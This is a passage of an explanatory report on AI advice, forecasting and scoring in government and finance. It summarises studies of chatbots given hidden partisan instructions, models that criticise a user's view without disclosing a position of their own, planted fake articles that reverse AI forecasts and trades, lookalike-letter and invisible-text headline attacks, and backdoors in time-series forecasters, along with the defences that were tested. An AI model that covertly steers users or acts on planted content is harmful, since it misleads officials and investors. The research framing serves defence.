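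On 19 August a federal judge, Christopher Cooper, called such citations "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He inferred this from the pattern, which does not prove that the department used AI. Nothing in the case suggests that an outsider planted the studies. The errors stayed in an official document, despite whatever review the department carried out, until its opponents went to court.

The errors occurred where the department needed evidence that hardly existed. The law reserves three-quarters of the programme's money for approaches that rigorous evaluation has shown to work, yet the department admitted in its notice a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy. If an official did ask a model for studies in favour of body literacy, the slant in that request could have led even a model with no slant on the subject to invent some.

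A planted slant would have been harder to expose. The lawyer could search for the titles and find nothing, but a search for the tile producers' fabricated study would find it on a website that looks like a trade journal. A slanted summary could also cite only genuine studies that support one side, in which case it would contain no false citations.

### A city budget and three chatbots

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether slanted advice from an AI influences people. The researchers recruited 299 Americans online, 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats, and randomly assigned each to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. They created the slant by attaching hidden instructions to every message, much as an insider could by editing a system prompt. Participants knew they would be talking to an AI, but not that it might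 be slanted.

In the opinion task, participants gave their views on two little-known subjects, one that liberals usually support, such as multifamily housing, and one that conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. They then asked the chatbot about each subject and gave their views again.

The conservative chatbot reduced support for the liberal subjects in both parties. In the researchers' statistical model, its effect compared with the neutral chatbot was 1.44 for Democrats and 1.42 for Republicans. These numbers are on a logarithmic scale, and converting them gives:

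e^1.44 ≈ 4.2 and e^1.42 ≈ 4.1

The odds of a larger shift in the conservative direction were about four times as high as with the neutral chatbot. The liberal chatbot did not increase support for these topics more than the neutral one did, because the neutral one had already moved both parties towards them. Some of that movement may have been learning, since people who find out what a policy does may like it, but the "neutral" chatbot still influenced people's views.

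The budget task is closer to government work. Participants played a mayor with money left to divide among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a division, received the chatbot's feedback, discussed it and made a final allocation. The largest shifts came when the chatbot's slant opposed the participant's party. The table gives the average change in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

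| Area | Democrats after conservative advice | Republicans after liberal advice |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 (−9.0 to −2.4) | +5.0 (+2.6 to +7.4) |
| Welfare | −2.7 (−4.7 to −0.8) | +3.4 (+1.7 to +5.2) |
| Public safety | +3.0 (+0.8 to +5.2) | −6.6 (−9.3 to −3.9) |
| Veterans | +5.5 (+3.0 to +8.0) | −1.8 (−4.4 to +0.7) |

If the mayor had $100 million to divide, the Democrats would cut education by an average of $5.7 million after a conversation of about five messages. But the shifts in the table are measured from each person's first proposal, and people who talked to the neutral chatbot changed their proposals too. Four of the eight shifts differ from the neutral group's by more than chance would easily explain: the Democrats' on education and veterans, and the Republicans' on education and public safety.

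Nearly half of the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget, while only a fifth asked for facts. The three versions used similar persuasive techniques but emphasised different things. The conservative version's replies focused on citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal version's on fairness and vulnerable residents. Like the trade briefing that omits one of the options, this kind of slant works through emphasis and leaves little for a fact-checker to find.

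Warning officials to watch for slant may not be enough. About 54% of the people who talked to a slanted chatbot recognised the slant, but Fisher and colleagues found no sign that they shifted less than the others. The experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. Participants who said they knew more than most people about AI did shift less in a few comparisons, but the researchers could not assign knowledge at random, so something else about them could explain this.

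The experiment shows that a deliberate slant can change what people decide, but it is a poor guide to how much a slant would change a real budget. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and newer models might be more persuasive or less likely to follow crude partisan instructions. The money was imaginary, so the participants' choices had no real consequences. They gave their final answer straight after the conversation, and the effect could have worn off within a week. They were also members of the public, whereas a finance official starts with last year's budget, knows what the teachers' union will say, and has to defend the result to a council. That experience should make the official harder to sway on a familiar question, but it would help less on an obscure question that has to be answered the same afternoon.

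### Slant in current models

Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, studied newer models that nobody had deliberately slanted for the test. They gave six models 220 questions on which reasonable people disagree, 50 of them about public policy, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. They first forced each model to choose a side and called that choice its position, meaning a behaviour rather than a belief. Then, in new conversations, they asked the model to argue for one side, or to help a user who leaned towards one side to think the question through.

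All six models could argue either side at close to full strength, whatever their own position. They behaved very differently when the user asked for help thinking.

To measure this, the researchers had two other models score each reply from −4 to +4, where a positive score means that the reply favours the tested model's own position. Call the score *a* when the user agrees with that position and *b* when the user disagrees. Then:

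model's influence = (a + b) ÷ 2

user's influence = (a − b) ÷ 2

If a reply always takes the user's side as strongly as possible, *a* is 4 and *b* is −4, so the model's influence is 0 and the user's is 4. If the reply is the same whatever the user thinks, *a* and *b* are equal and the user's influence is 0. The results for the policy questions were:

| Model | Model's influence | User's influence | Replies with no verdict |
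|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Adding and subtracting the two influences gives the average scores, *a* and *b*. For GPT-5.6 Terra, *a* is 2.94 and *b* is −2.56, so two officials with opposite opinions would both get good arguments for what they already thought. For Grok, *a* is 2.93 and *b* is 0.11, so an official who agreed with Grok's position would get strong support, while one who disagreed would on average get a reply that favoured neither side. On some questions, Grok's position did not change with the user's opinion. For example, every reply about student debt began with "No".

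Ministral, Qwen and GPT pose a different problem for a ministry than Grok does, because their replies on policy mostly amplify the official's slant rather than the model's. A department that has already made up its mind can get a persuasive case for its decision and mistake it for independent analysis. Ascher recommends that officials avoid questions that contain the desired answer, ask for the main objections before a conclusion, and show their reviewers the prompts as well as the output. Reviewers at the Transportation Department would have to work quickly because of the seven-day deletion rule.

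If a model follows the user's opinion this closely, an official who has a firm view may override a slant that an attacker has planted. The slant would probably have more effect when an official asks a neutral question, because the model then has no opinion to follow. Pradhan and colleagues did not test users without an opinion, so this is a guess.

Claude and Muse avoided a verdict on policy equally often, but for different reasons. When the researchers forced a choice, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Claude on only 4%, a difference that would not be visible in their everyday replies.

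A model can also contain a position that its replies do not show. The researchers trained a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect whether a user's opinion matched the model's position. On policy questions, the probe was right 88% of the time for Ministral, compared with 53% for a basic guess, even though Ministral's replies followed the user most closely. When the researchers pushed this internal activity in the opposite direction, the advice reversed in two of the three open-weight models. The signal therefore seems to influence the advice, although it may partly reflect something broader, such as the model's general manner as an assistant.

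Users rarely learn that a model has a position. When a reply criticised only the user's side of the question, 85% of the time it did not mention that the model had a view of its own. This figure covers all five subjects in the study, which included moral dilemmas, etiquette and software as well as policy, and the models pushed their own positions more than four times as hard on moral questions as on policy. It also leaves out most replies, since only 31% were one-sidedly critical. The share of all replies that criticised the user's side without disclosing a view is:

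0.31 × 0.85 ≈ 0.26, or 26%

The criticism depended on the model's position, appearing in 46% of replies to users who disagreed with the model and 16% of replies to users who agreed. Disclosure ranged from 42% of Claude's critical replies to 1% of Grok's and none of Muse's. Grok's replies often contradicted the user openly but presented the verdict as the answer, not as an opinion. When the researchers reworded the questions so that the user had to make the decision personally, disclosure roughly doubled, but only to 15% of replies overall.

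These results come from short English conversations that used one form of wording for each type of request, and other models did all the scoring. They show ordinary slant rather than tampering, since the differences, intended or not, come from how each developer trained its model.

### Reasons to expect less influence

Fisher and colleagues measured how people reacted to a chatbot instructed to be partisan. An ordinary model's slant is usually milder, and Pradhan and colleagues cite research by Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues suggesting that its effect in normal conversation could be too small to detect. Accidental slant is therefore less worrying for any single decision, but an attacker who plants a slant can choose how strong to make it. A stronger slant should change more minds but is also easier to notice, though noticing did not help Fisher's participants much.

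Fisher and colleagues tested members of the public, and Pradhan and colleagues tested only models, so neither experiment shows what happens when a civil servant with real responsibility receives slanted advice on a subject they know. Researchers could test this by giving trade officials either an accurate or a slanted briefing on the tile dispute, letting them consult colleagues as usual, and comparing their recommendations.

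Ministers rarely depend on one source. The trade minister would also hear from government lawyers, the embassy and the exporters, who know what they stand to lose and would protest if the estimate were a fraction of the true figure. A slanted briefing would have more influence if there were no organised group on the other side, or if the lawyers and the embassy had all asked the same assistant, since their agreement would look like independent confirmation. A second assistant from another company might expose a slant in the first one's weights, because the companies' models differ in their positions, but it would help less against a planted web page that both could retrieve.

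Nearly everyone recommends human review as a safeguard. Ascher compares a model to a junior employee, whose work can be very useful as long as a manager reads it properly. He argues that an agency should produce no more AI text than its staff have time to review. But the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, proposed about 12 minutes of human review for each AI-generated proposal to remove a regulation, according to Notice & Comment. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer could read 3,000 words once in that time, but would have no time left to check the sources.

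Courts provide a later check, at least on US regulations. Former federal officials told SEJ's source that judges might overturn rules made with AI, and *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports concern that agencies will find such decisions harder to explain and defend. The risk of losing in court gives agencies a reason to be careful. But the trade minister's choice between a quota and a legal challenge would probably never come before a judge, and neither would most of the advice officials give in private.

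Anyone who wants to change a policy can lobby for it, which is legal and often works. Even dishonest lobbying can be simpler than corrupting a model. Skerry recounts that Southern California's air pollution authority rejected a proposal to phase out gas-powered appliances after it received more than 20,000 AI-generated comments opposing it. The comments may not have been the reason, but whoever sent them did not need access to any model that the authority used. If an agency uses a model to summarise public comments, however, mass-generated comments also reach the model. Writing them to distort the summary is retrieval poisoning, and the agency has to accept them because it invited the public to comment.

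## False evidence in market forecasts and trading

On 23 April 2013 a group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false one-sentence report of explosions at the White House. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) recounts that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes, though the fall was brief.

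Fraudsters have used false information to move market prices. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) cites a false takeover offer that raised the shares of the cosmetics company Avon by 20% in 2015, and a fake Walmart press release that raised the price of the cryptocurrency Litecoin by about 30% in 2021. The people behind a fake report on Farmland Partners, an American property company, had bet beforehand that its shares would fall, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2025). These fabrications were deliberate, but nobody has shown that they were aimed at AI models.

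In 2013, a person at a trading desk might have wondered why no other outlet had the White House story. A program that reads the news and places its own orders may trade before anyone asks that question. Professional firms are no longer the only users of such programs. The American broker Robinhood lets customers connect AI agents to their accounts, and Wang and Saxena note that two other brokers have followed. An attacker may not need to hijack a famous account, because these programs can read far more sources than a person could, including obscure ones.

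The evidence on AI forecasters and traders comes from researchers who planted false material in their own simulations. It shows what deliberate tampering could do, but none of these studies documents an attack on a system managing real money.

### One article among five

Zhang and Stadie tested an attacker who knows only the question a forecasting system will face and can do nothing except publish an article. They used 183 questions about share prices and 308 from prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections, matches and inflation figures. For each question, a separate AI model wrote a plausible news story about an invented event that favoured one answer. The stories contained no instructions to the forecasting model, and Zhang and Stadie added them only to private archives of genuine 2026 news.

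In one example, the average of eight forecasts for Disney's shares was a rise of 1.4% over five days. When the archive included a false story about a $2.5 billion fine, the average was a fall of 2.4%.

In the first experiment, each model made forecasts from five news passages with the planted article at the top. The reversal rate, the share of forecasts initially opposing the article that switched to agree with it, was 82% for stocks and 74% for prediction markets. For stocks, it ranged from 75% to 97% across the five models, each from a different company. Sports forecasts were the hardest to influence, with a reversal rate of 51%, compared with 83% for economic forecasts and 88% for political ones.

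Some forecasts would have changed even without the false article. When the researchers reran the stock questions with no planted article, 17% of the opposing forecasts switched sides. A genuine article put in the same position as the false one changed 22% of stock decisions and 17% of prediction-market decisions, while the false article changed 64% and 52%.

This control shows that the effect doesn't come merely from adding a document. It doesn't show that models respond more to false news than to true news, because the genuine articles weren't written to settle the question. A good forecaster should react strongly to a real $2.5 billion fine, but the model has no way to tell a real fine from an invented one. When the researchers asked models whether single passages were fabricated, the models flagged 98% of the planted articles but also 46% of the genuine ones. The models' knowledge ended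 before the events in question, so any surprising news could look false.

The text did contain some clues. When the models were told that exactly one of five passages was fake, they picked the right one 94% of the time. But a forecaster is never told this, and only about 6% of the written explanations for the forecasts included any doubt about the invented event.

Contradictory stories did not make the models more cautious. One model expected Texas Instruments shares to rise 0.6% over five days. After receiving two false stories, one about a large contract and one about a lawsuit, it forecast a 4% rise when the contract came first and a 6.5% fall when the lawsuit did. Most explanations in this experiment mentioned the conflict, but none of the 614 expressed uncertainty about which way the price would move. If two interest groups planted opposite stories, the effects would therefore not cancel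 out.

### Finding the article

The 82% reversal rate matters only if the system finds the article, so Zhang and Stadie added the planted articles to their archives and let three systems run their own searches. The simplest system searched once and made one forecast. The other two were rebuilt versions of systems in use. In one, the AIA Forecaster, ten agents search separately and a supervisor reviews their forecasts. The other, from xAI, averages eight forecasts by Grok.

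The first figure in each table cell is how often the system found the article. The second is the share of all opposing forecasts that switched sides, whether or not the system had found the article.

| System | Stocks | Sports | Politics | Economic releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 17%; 33% | 23%; 16% | 33%; 31% | 28%; 30% |
| AIA Forecaster | 88%; 33% | 88%; 22% | 98%; 63% | 89%; 46% |
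| Grok system | 90%; 41% | 85%; 26% | 97%; 74% | 83%; 57% |

The stock figures overstate the article's effect. Roughly 20% of opposing stock forecasts switched even when the single-search system had not found the article, so most of that system's 33% switch rate is noise. The equivalent figure on prediction markets was only 5%, so the 63% and 74% switch rates for politics are strong evidence that the article changed the forecasts.

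The systems built for thorough research were the most exposed, because ten agents with different search terms find more than a single agent does. However, the figure of about 90% only means that at least one of the ten agents, or one of the eight Grok runs, came across the article. The archives also held only about 3,000 to 4,500 passages each, and a planted article would compete with far more material on the open web.

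When the questions asked whether a price would pass a certain level, the planted article had to compete with many genuine price reports in the archives, and searches returned it in only 5% of cases. Once the model had read it, however, the article reversed 88% of opposing forecasts. These results suggest that a well-covered commodity price, the opposite of a data void, is harder to attack than an obscure trade dispute.

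Averaging several forecasts gave limited protection that varied by model. When the planted article was placed in every agent's first search results, the AIA design had a reversal rate of 54% with three smaller models and 96% with Grok 4.20. Its supervisor flagged the story's weak sourcing in 29% of attacked runs, but it can overrule the agents only when its confidence is high. When the system ran its own searches, the supervisor overruled the agents in 15 of 180 runs, and in 11 of those it moved the forecast towards the planted article's claim.

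### Whether accuracy hides the harm

Zhang and Stadie argue that users could not discover the attack by checking how often the forecasts were right. On the stock questions, the forecasters got the direction right 48% of the time without the planted article and 52% with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Overall accuracy changed so little because it fell from 50% to 15% where the attacker's direction turned out to be wrong and rose from 46% to 86% where it turned out to be right.

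The two effects cancel because these forecasters had no accuracy to lose. A forecaster that is right on 50 of 100 questions, and then follows an attacker who guesses at random, will still be right on about 50. A skilled forecaster has more to lose. Let *p* be its normal accuracy and *r* the reversal rate, and assume that forecasts already on the attacker's side stay there. On the half of the questions where the attacker is wrong, the forecaster loses a share *r* of its correct answers. On the other half, it corrects a share *r* of its mistakes. The result is:

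accuracy under attack = p − r × (p − 0.5)

With *p* at 50%, accuracy does not change. With *p* at 70% and *r* at 80%, it becomes:

0.70 − 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.54, or 54%

A fall from 70% to 54% should be noticeable in a long record of forecasts.

Zhang and Stadie repeated the accuracy test on a second set of stock questions, but normal accuracy there was only 55%. They report no accuracy figures for the 308 prediction-market questions, where a forecaster can do much better than chance by following the betting odds. On those questions, the attacker's planted article usually supported the outcome that was less likely according to the odds.

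Suppose that favourites win 75% of the time and the forecaster always backs them. With the 74% reversal rate from the experiment, its accuracy would fall to:

(0.26 × 75%) + (0.74 × 25%) = 38%

The 75% figure is made up, but accuracy would fall for any forecaster that had been following reliable odds. So the claim that accuracy hides the harm holds for short-term share prices, which are close to unpredictable, but probably fails for elections or economic releases if someone attacks many questions at once.

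Measuring average accuracy can also fail to reveal an attack, because someone with a stake in one decision needs to change only one forecast, and one extra mistake among 500 barely moves the average. For the same reason, detecting a slant takes many answers.

### What the defences cost

Zhang and Stadie tested two ways to protect a forecaster. A filter has the model judge each passage separately and discard any it considers fabricated. Partitioned retrieval divides the archive into eight parts, makes one forecast from each, and reports the median. A single planted article can affect only one of the eight forecasts.

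Against one article, the filter cut the reversal rate from 74% to 23%, and partitioning cut it from 82% to 14%. But the filter discarded 34% of the genuine passages and nearly half of the genuine breaking news, which is what a forecaster most needs. With no attack under way, the filter changed 27% of the system's decisions, compared with 18% when the researchers ran the unprotected system twice. Partitioning changed 21%, compared with 9%.

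Both defences fail against an attacker who adapts. Under partitioning, several versions of the same story can land in different parts of the archive, and planting four versions raised the share of switched forecasts from 15% to 38%. A genuine article with one altered fact got through the filter about two-thirds of the time, but it was less persuasive than an invented story and reversed only 32% of the opposing forecasts.

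Together, the two defences reduced the effect of four articles of either kind to about the level of ordinary noise. Sixteen altered copies raised the share of switched forecasts to 18%. Zhang and Stadie count this as a defeat of the defences under a rule they had set in advance, but with only 42 questions, 18% is not clearly different from the 9% that switched without an attack. The share of all decisions that changed was 17% with the copies and 9% without them, which is better evidence that the copies had some effect.

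The combination needs 48 model calls for each forecast instead of one, discards 39% of the genuine news, and makes the forecaster more likely to return a number too small to act on. It also requires control of the archive, which has to be divided into eight parts. A bank that forecasts from its own news database could do this, but a system that searches the open web could not.

A simpler option is to give less weight to events that only one source reports. The AIA supervisor already identified weak sourcing in some runs, and a rule could let it discount those reports. Zhang and Stadie have not tested this, and it would slow the response to genuine exclusives. A list of approved sources might also help, but they point out that it would probably include press-release services, where anyone can pay to publish.

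### Programs that trade on the news

A trading program acts on its conclusions by placing orders, whereas a forecast may go unread. Wang and Saxena built a simple trading program around GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The program received prices and news for one of 15 American stocks and decided whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares to trade. The researchers then added a false news item and recorded whether the order changed.

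False news items changed the program's trading decision in 62% of cases on average, across 3,750 runs in a study that covered about 10,000 decisions. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because none of 150 repeated decisions changed without a false item. Attempts to override the program's instructions, the attack that most security tests look for, worked only 14% of the time. The program ignored commands unrelated to trading, but it was designed to act on news.

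An attack counts as successful here if it changes the order at all, even in a way the attacker did not want. In a separate test with false reports of specific events, 87% of the changes went in the intended direction. Reports about regulators changed 67% of decisions, and vague claims about investors' mood changed 26%. In one test, a false report of a chief executive's arrest changed every decision, but it changed none after the researchers removed either its source or its urgent tone. Genuine breaking news has the same features, so a program that ignored them would miss real events.

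The average also combines widely different results for individual stocks, from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. The program was easiest to influence when it held no shares in a company. When it already held some, it was going to sell anyway, so the false items made no difference.

In a test of five strong attacks, GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of cases, about the same rate as the older GPT-4o. Four low-cost models from three companies changed theirs in 46% to 72% of cases when the false item looked like any other headline. Wang and Saxena argue that private investors will use cheap, fast models because news loses its value within minutes. This argument is reasonable for someone who trades by the minute, but less so for a fund that decides once a day.

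Another experiment found a much lower rate. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes AutoRedTrader, a system that refined false financial news based on a trading agent's reactions. About 69% of the items reached the agent's decision, but only 26.7% changed the trade. Wang and Saxena note that this test used Bitcoin data, so the lower rate may be due to the asset, the agent or the false news itself.

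How agents work together can matter more than how many there are. In a smaller test on eight stocks, a false item changed 75% of a single agent's decisions. The figure fell to 9% when three analysts reported to an aggregator that compared their findings before a trader acted. When the analysts debated instead, it was 74%, because the discussion made them appear to agree on the false item. The AIA Forecaster also had a top-level reviewer, but its rules usually kept the reviewer's doubts from affecting the result.

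An attacker can use false news to choose the direction of a victim's trades, but whether those trades make money depends on the market. Wang and Saxena simulated two months of trading with accounts of $10,000 that could borrow another $10,000. Repeated false good news left the accounts $1,309 better off on average than without the attack, because the stocks happened to rise. Repeated false bad news left them $309 worse off.

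*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) simulated a larger portfolio, with $1 million in ten American stocks from February 2024 to April 2025. The system combined a numerical price forecast with FinBERT, a language model that rates financial news as good or bad. Without interference, it earned 19.2%.

The attacker could alter the headlines about one company on one day without a human reader seeing the change. One method used lookalike letters so that the model failed to recognise the company's name. The other added invisible text that made the news seem bad. Rizvani and colleagues simulated both methods for every stock on each day it had news. On average, the first method reduced the return by 3.7 percentage points and the second by 3.2, or about $37,000 and $32,000.

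The 17.7-point loss that the study highlights is the worst result among thousands of simulations. It came from altering Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024. Altering Nvidia headlines with lookalike letters the next day would have raised the return by 4.6 points. One changed decision leaves the portfolio with different holdings, and every later trade starts from there, so the final effect depends on months of price movements that no attacker could predict. An attacker could expect to cause some loss, but could not plan on one that large.

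Even the worst case left a profit of about 1.5%. The owner would have had no untouched version of the portfolio for comparison and might have blamed the market. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, most research systems at this stage do not record which inputs went into each decision.

FinBERT was unusually vulnerable. Lookalike letters changed the return by an average of only 2 points when GPT-5 replaced it, and half a point when OpenAI's o3 did, because o3 often recognised the letters. A short program that converted the letters back stopped this attack completely, but invisible text takes too many forms for such a simple fix.

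The researchers also surveyed 27 finance professionals, and 19 said AI was at least somewhat commonly used in their industry to analyse news or trade on it. The sample is small and the researchers chose whom to invite, but the responses suggest that the simulated system resembles real ones.

### When many programs read the same post

One misled trading agent is a problem for its owner, but thousands making the same mistake together could move the market. Wang and Saxena argue that agents are likely to make the same mistakes because they use the same public feeds and a small number of underlying models. In their simulation, each item of false good news led the agent to buy about $16,000 of shares, most of what it could afford.

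Suppose that 10,000 such programs follow one stock. If each buys or sells at random, most of the orders cancel out, and the typical imbalance is:

√10,000 × $16,000 = $1.6 million

If they all read the same false story and buy, it is:

10,000 × $16,000 = $160 million

The programs are no more likely to be misled in the second case than in the first, but their errors are now in the same direction. Someone who had bought the shares beforehand could sell them to the programs at the higher price, much as the people behind the Farmland Partners report bet on a fall. This requires money and a trading account as well as a false post.

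It is uncertain how closely real trading programs would move together. Wang and Saxena did not simulate the effect of the orders on prices, and they know of no estimate of how many automated readers took part in the 2013 crash. Other traders might see the price jump and sell, which would limit the damage. Models can also react differently to the same market. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) describes a test in which three current models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, each made 324 trading decisions and responded differently to price changes alone. A shared false story could still reduce some of these differences, since all four low-cost models in Wang and Saxena's test often changed their decisions after reading one.

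### Backdoors in numerical forecasts

Numerical forecasting models, such as one that predicts a retailer's sales from past sales, are out of reach of a fake article, but someone who can alter their historical data can plant a backdoor. Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, express the poisoned training data as:

Y = Y₀ + TΔ

Here Y₀ is what really happened after a given stretch of past data, and Y is what the poisoned record shows. T is 1 if the past data contain the trigger and 0 otherwise. Δ is the change the attacker makes.

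Suppose a tile maker forecasts next week's orders from the previous 12 weeks. The genuine figure is 1,000 pallets, and the attacker wants the forecast to be 300 too low whenever a certain small pattern appears in the recent figures. The training data then contain:

Without the trigger: Y = 1,000 + 0 × (−300) = 1,000

With the trigger: Y = 1,000 + 1 × (−300) = 700

A model that learns from enough of these examples will forecast about 700 when the pattern appears and behave normally otherwise. The attacker needs access twice, first to alter the historical data and later to insert the pattern into live data. An outsider would find this difficult, but a company that supplies the sales figures could do both.

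The attacker can vary the size of the change to make it less obvious. If Δ is −200, −300 and −400 in three examples, a model that minimises squared error learns the average, −300. Obioma and colleagues prove that the backdoor works only if this average is not zero, and they defend against it by looking for the repeated pattern that results.

According to *TimeGuard* (2026), earlier attacks on time-series data made a model misclassify a whole recording, such as a physiological signal. Lin, Liu and colleagues were the first to plant a backdoor in a forecasting model, in *BACKTIME* (2024). They tested it on road traffic, weather and electrical equipment data. When the trigger was present, the forecasts were 44% to 84% closer to the attacker's chosen pattern than those of a clean model. Without the trigger, they were about as accurate as a clean model's, and sometimes more accurate. Two anomaly-detection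 programs did little better than guessing.

Lin and colleagues describe the poisoning rate as 3% of time steps and 30% of variables, which sounds small. But each poisoned moment involved a trigger of four steps and a false outcome of seven, so the altered share of the data could be as high as:

0.03 × 11 × 0.30 ≈ 0.10, or 10%

The true share is lower where the altered stretches overlap, but it is still likely to be far above the 0.00016% that was enough to plant a backdoor in a large language model. Someone who compared the data with an original copy could find many changes.

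BackTime changes the forecast immediately after the trigger. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) describes a version that changes it at a later time the attacker chooses, so the tile maker's forecast could be right for the next two weeks and wrong for the third. On weather data, this version also produced forecasts closer to the attacker's intended pattern, with an average distance of 3.48, compared with 23.22 for BackTime.

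Obioma and colleagues compared four published attacks. They counted an attack as successful if the forecast was closer to the attacker's pattern than to what happened. In the strongest result, on electricity data, the success rate was 99.9% with the trigger and about 0.1% without it. For BackTime, the average difference between the two rates was 64 percentage points.

A small forecast error can cost more than a large one. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, studied software that runs local electricity networks using forecasts of output from small generators such as solar panels. Their attack, which searches for the distortion that would harm the network most, caused greater operating losses than BackTime while changing the forecast less. For the tile maker, 300 missing pallets might hardly matter in a quiet month but could be expensive in the week when managers set the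 year's production.

Researchers got these results by poisoning public datasets or their own models. The tests covered traffic, weather and electricity, so they are only indirect evidence about sales figures or national accounts.

### Investment and government forecasts

Of these studies, the work on electricity networks comes closest to tracing how a corrupted forecast affects an operating decision outside finance. Judging the effect on company investment and public policy requires more inference, because managers and ministers have other information and more time to decide.

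A forecast has the most influence when a decision is close. Suppose the exporters in the tile dispute are considering a kiln that costs €4 million. It will earn €10 million over its life if the foreign duty ends within a year, and €1 million if the duty stays. If *p* is the forecast probability that the duty ends, the expected gain in millions of euros is:

10p + 1 × (1 − p) − 4 = 9p − 3

The kiln is worth building if *p* is above one-third. At 45%, the expected gain is about €1 million. If a planted story lowers the forecast to 25%, the company expects to lose €750,000 by building, so it does not build. A story that lowered the forecast from 80% to 60% would mislead the company just as much but would not change its decision.

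Long-term investments may be less exposed to a single article. In Zhang and Stadie's second set of stock questions, the reversal rate was 72% for forecasts seven days ahead and 54% for those 30 days ahead. A kiln lasts for decades, so a false story about this month's sales should have little effect on its value. A false story about whether the duty will survive matters much more, because the whole investment depends on the duty.

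Governments face similar questions about inflation, elections abroad and possible conflicts. Economic forecasts usually have some protection, because a finance ministry works from official statistics and can compare several models. An attacker would have to alter figures that many people use to plant a backdoor. Attackers can more easily reach a model that reads news. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, 46% to 57% of opposing forecasts about economic releases switched sides in the two rebuilt systems, even though they had to find the article themselves.

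Geopolitical forecasts are probably even more exposed. Political questions had the highest rates in the same tests, and questions such as whether a small neighbour will close its border may have few reliable public sources. A foreign ministry, unlike a share-trading program, can ask its embassy. It could also check its AI assistant's forecast against a prediction market, but AI forecasting systems trade there too. If they had read the same planted article, their trades could move the market price in the same direction and appear to confirm the forecast.

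## Distorted scores in the allocation of money and services

Slanted advice can shift a budget by persuading the person who sets it, as it did with the imaginary mayors in the chatbot experiment, but a score can move money without persuading anyone. If a model rates 500 grant applications and an office funds the 100 with the highest scores, most applicants' results may depend on a number that no official has examined.

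### Labels, cut-offs and formulas

Allocation systems usually treat a model's output as a yes/no label, a place in a ranking with a cut-off, or a number in a formula that divides a fund. A small distortion has different effects in each case.

Suppose the exporting country in the tile dispute pays €50,000 to every firm that a model labels as harmed by the duty. A distortion in the model changes a firm's payment only if it flips the label, and the change is then the full €50,000. Wrongly labelling one firm as harmed doesn't reduce the payments to others, because the treasury covers the extra cost. The wording of the question matters as much as the model, since a slightly broader definition of "harmed" flips every borderline case at once.

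Now suppose 500 firms apply and there is only enough money for 100. The model scores them from 0 to 100, and the scores are evenly spread, with five firms to each point, so the cut-off is 80. Adding two points to one firm's score changes its result only if it had between 78 and 80, which is true of ten firms, or 2% of the applicants. A random error of this size therefore usually has no effect, but an attacker would pick one of those ten firms. The lowest-scoring firm above the cut-off would then lose €50,000, although its own score had not changed.

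In a formula, every change in a score moves some money. Suppose a government divides $1 billion among 100 school districts in proportion to their need scores, and all the scores are equal. Each district gets $10 million. If someone raises one score by 5%, from 1 to 1.05, the scores add up to 100.05, and the payments become:

Favoured district: $1 billion × 1.05 ÷ 100.05 ≈ $10,495,000

Each other district: $1 billion × 1 ÷ 100.05 ≈ $9,995,000

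The favoured district gains about $495,000, and each of the other 99 loses about $5,000.

Raising all 100 scores by 5% would not affect the allocation under this formula, because every district's share would stay the same, though the same error would push extra firms over a fixed threshold. If the model instead raised the scores of only 50 districts by 5%, say those that vote for one party, each would gain about $244,000, and the other 50 would lose $12.2 million in total.

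### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In spring 2025, the US government used yes/no labels from ChatGPT to help choose which humanities grants to cancel. Nobody poisoned the model, but a lawsuit has since produced an unusually detailed account of how officials treated its answers.

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) funds research, archives, museum work and documentaries. President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders and took over the review. Neither had previously worked in government or administered grants,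 according to federal judge McMahon (2026) in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No", give a reason, and be under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

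The words "at all" made the question very broad, and many of the answers are hard to defend under any definition. ChatGPT labelled a history of the plastics industry's influence on city building codes as DEI, giving a reason that mentioned only plastics, waste and infrastructure. It also applied the label to a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs and to a project to recover damaged ancient Jewish texts. Another grant labelled DEI gave a North Carolina museum $349,000 to replace its heating and air conditioning. The stated reason was that better-preserved collections would give "greater access to diverse audiences". Rogelberg (2026), in the Fortune article *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC*, counted 11 grants for similar equipment in the spreadsheet, of which only two had the label.

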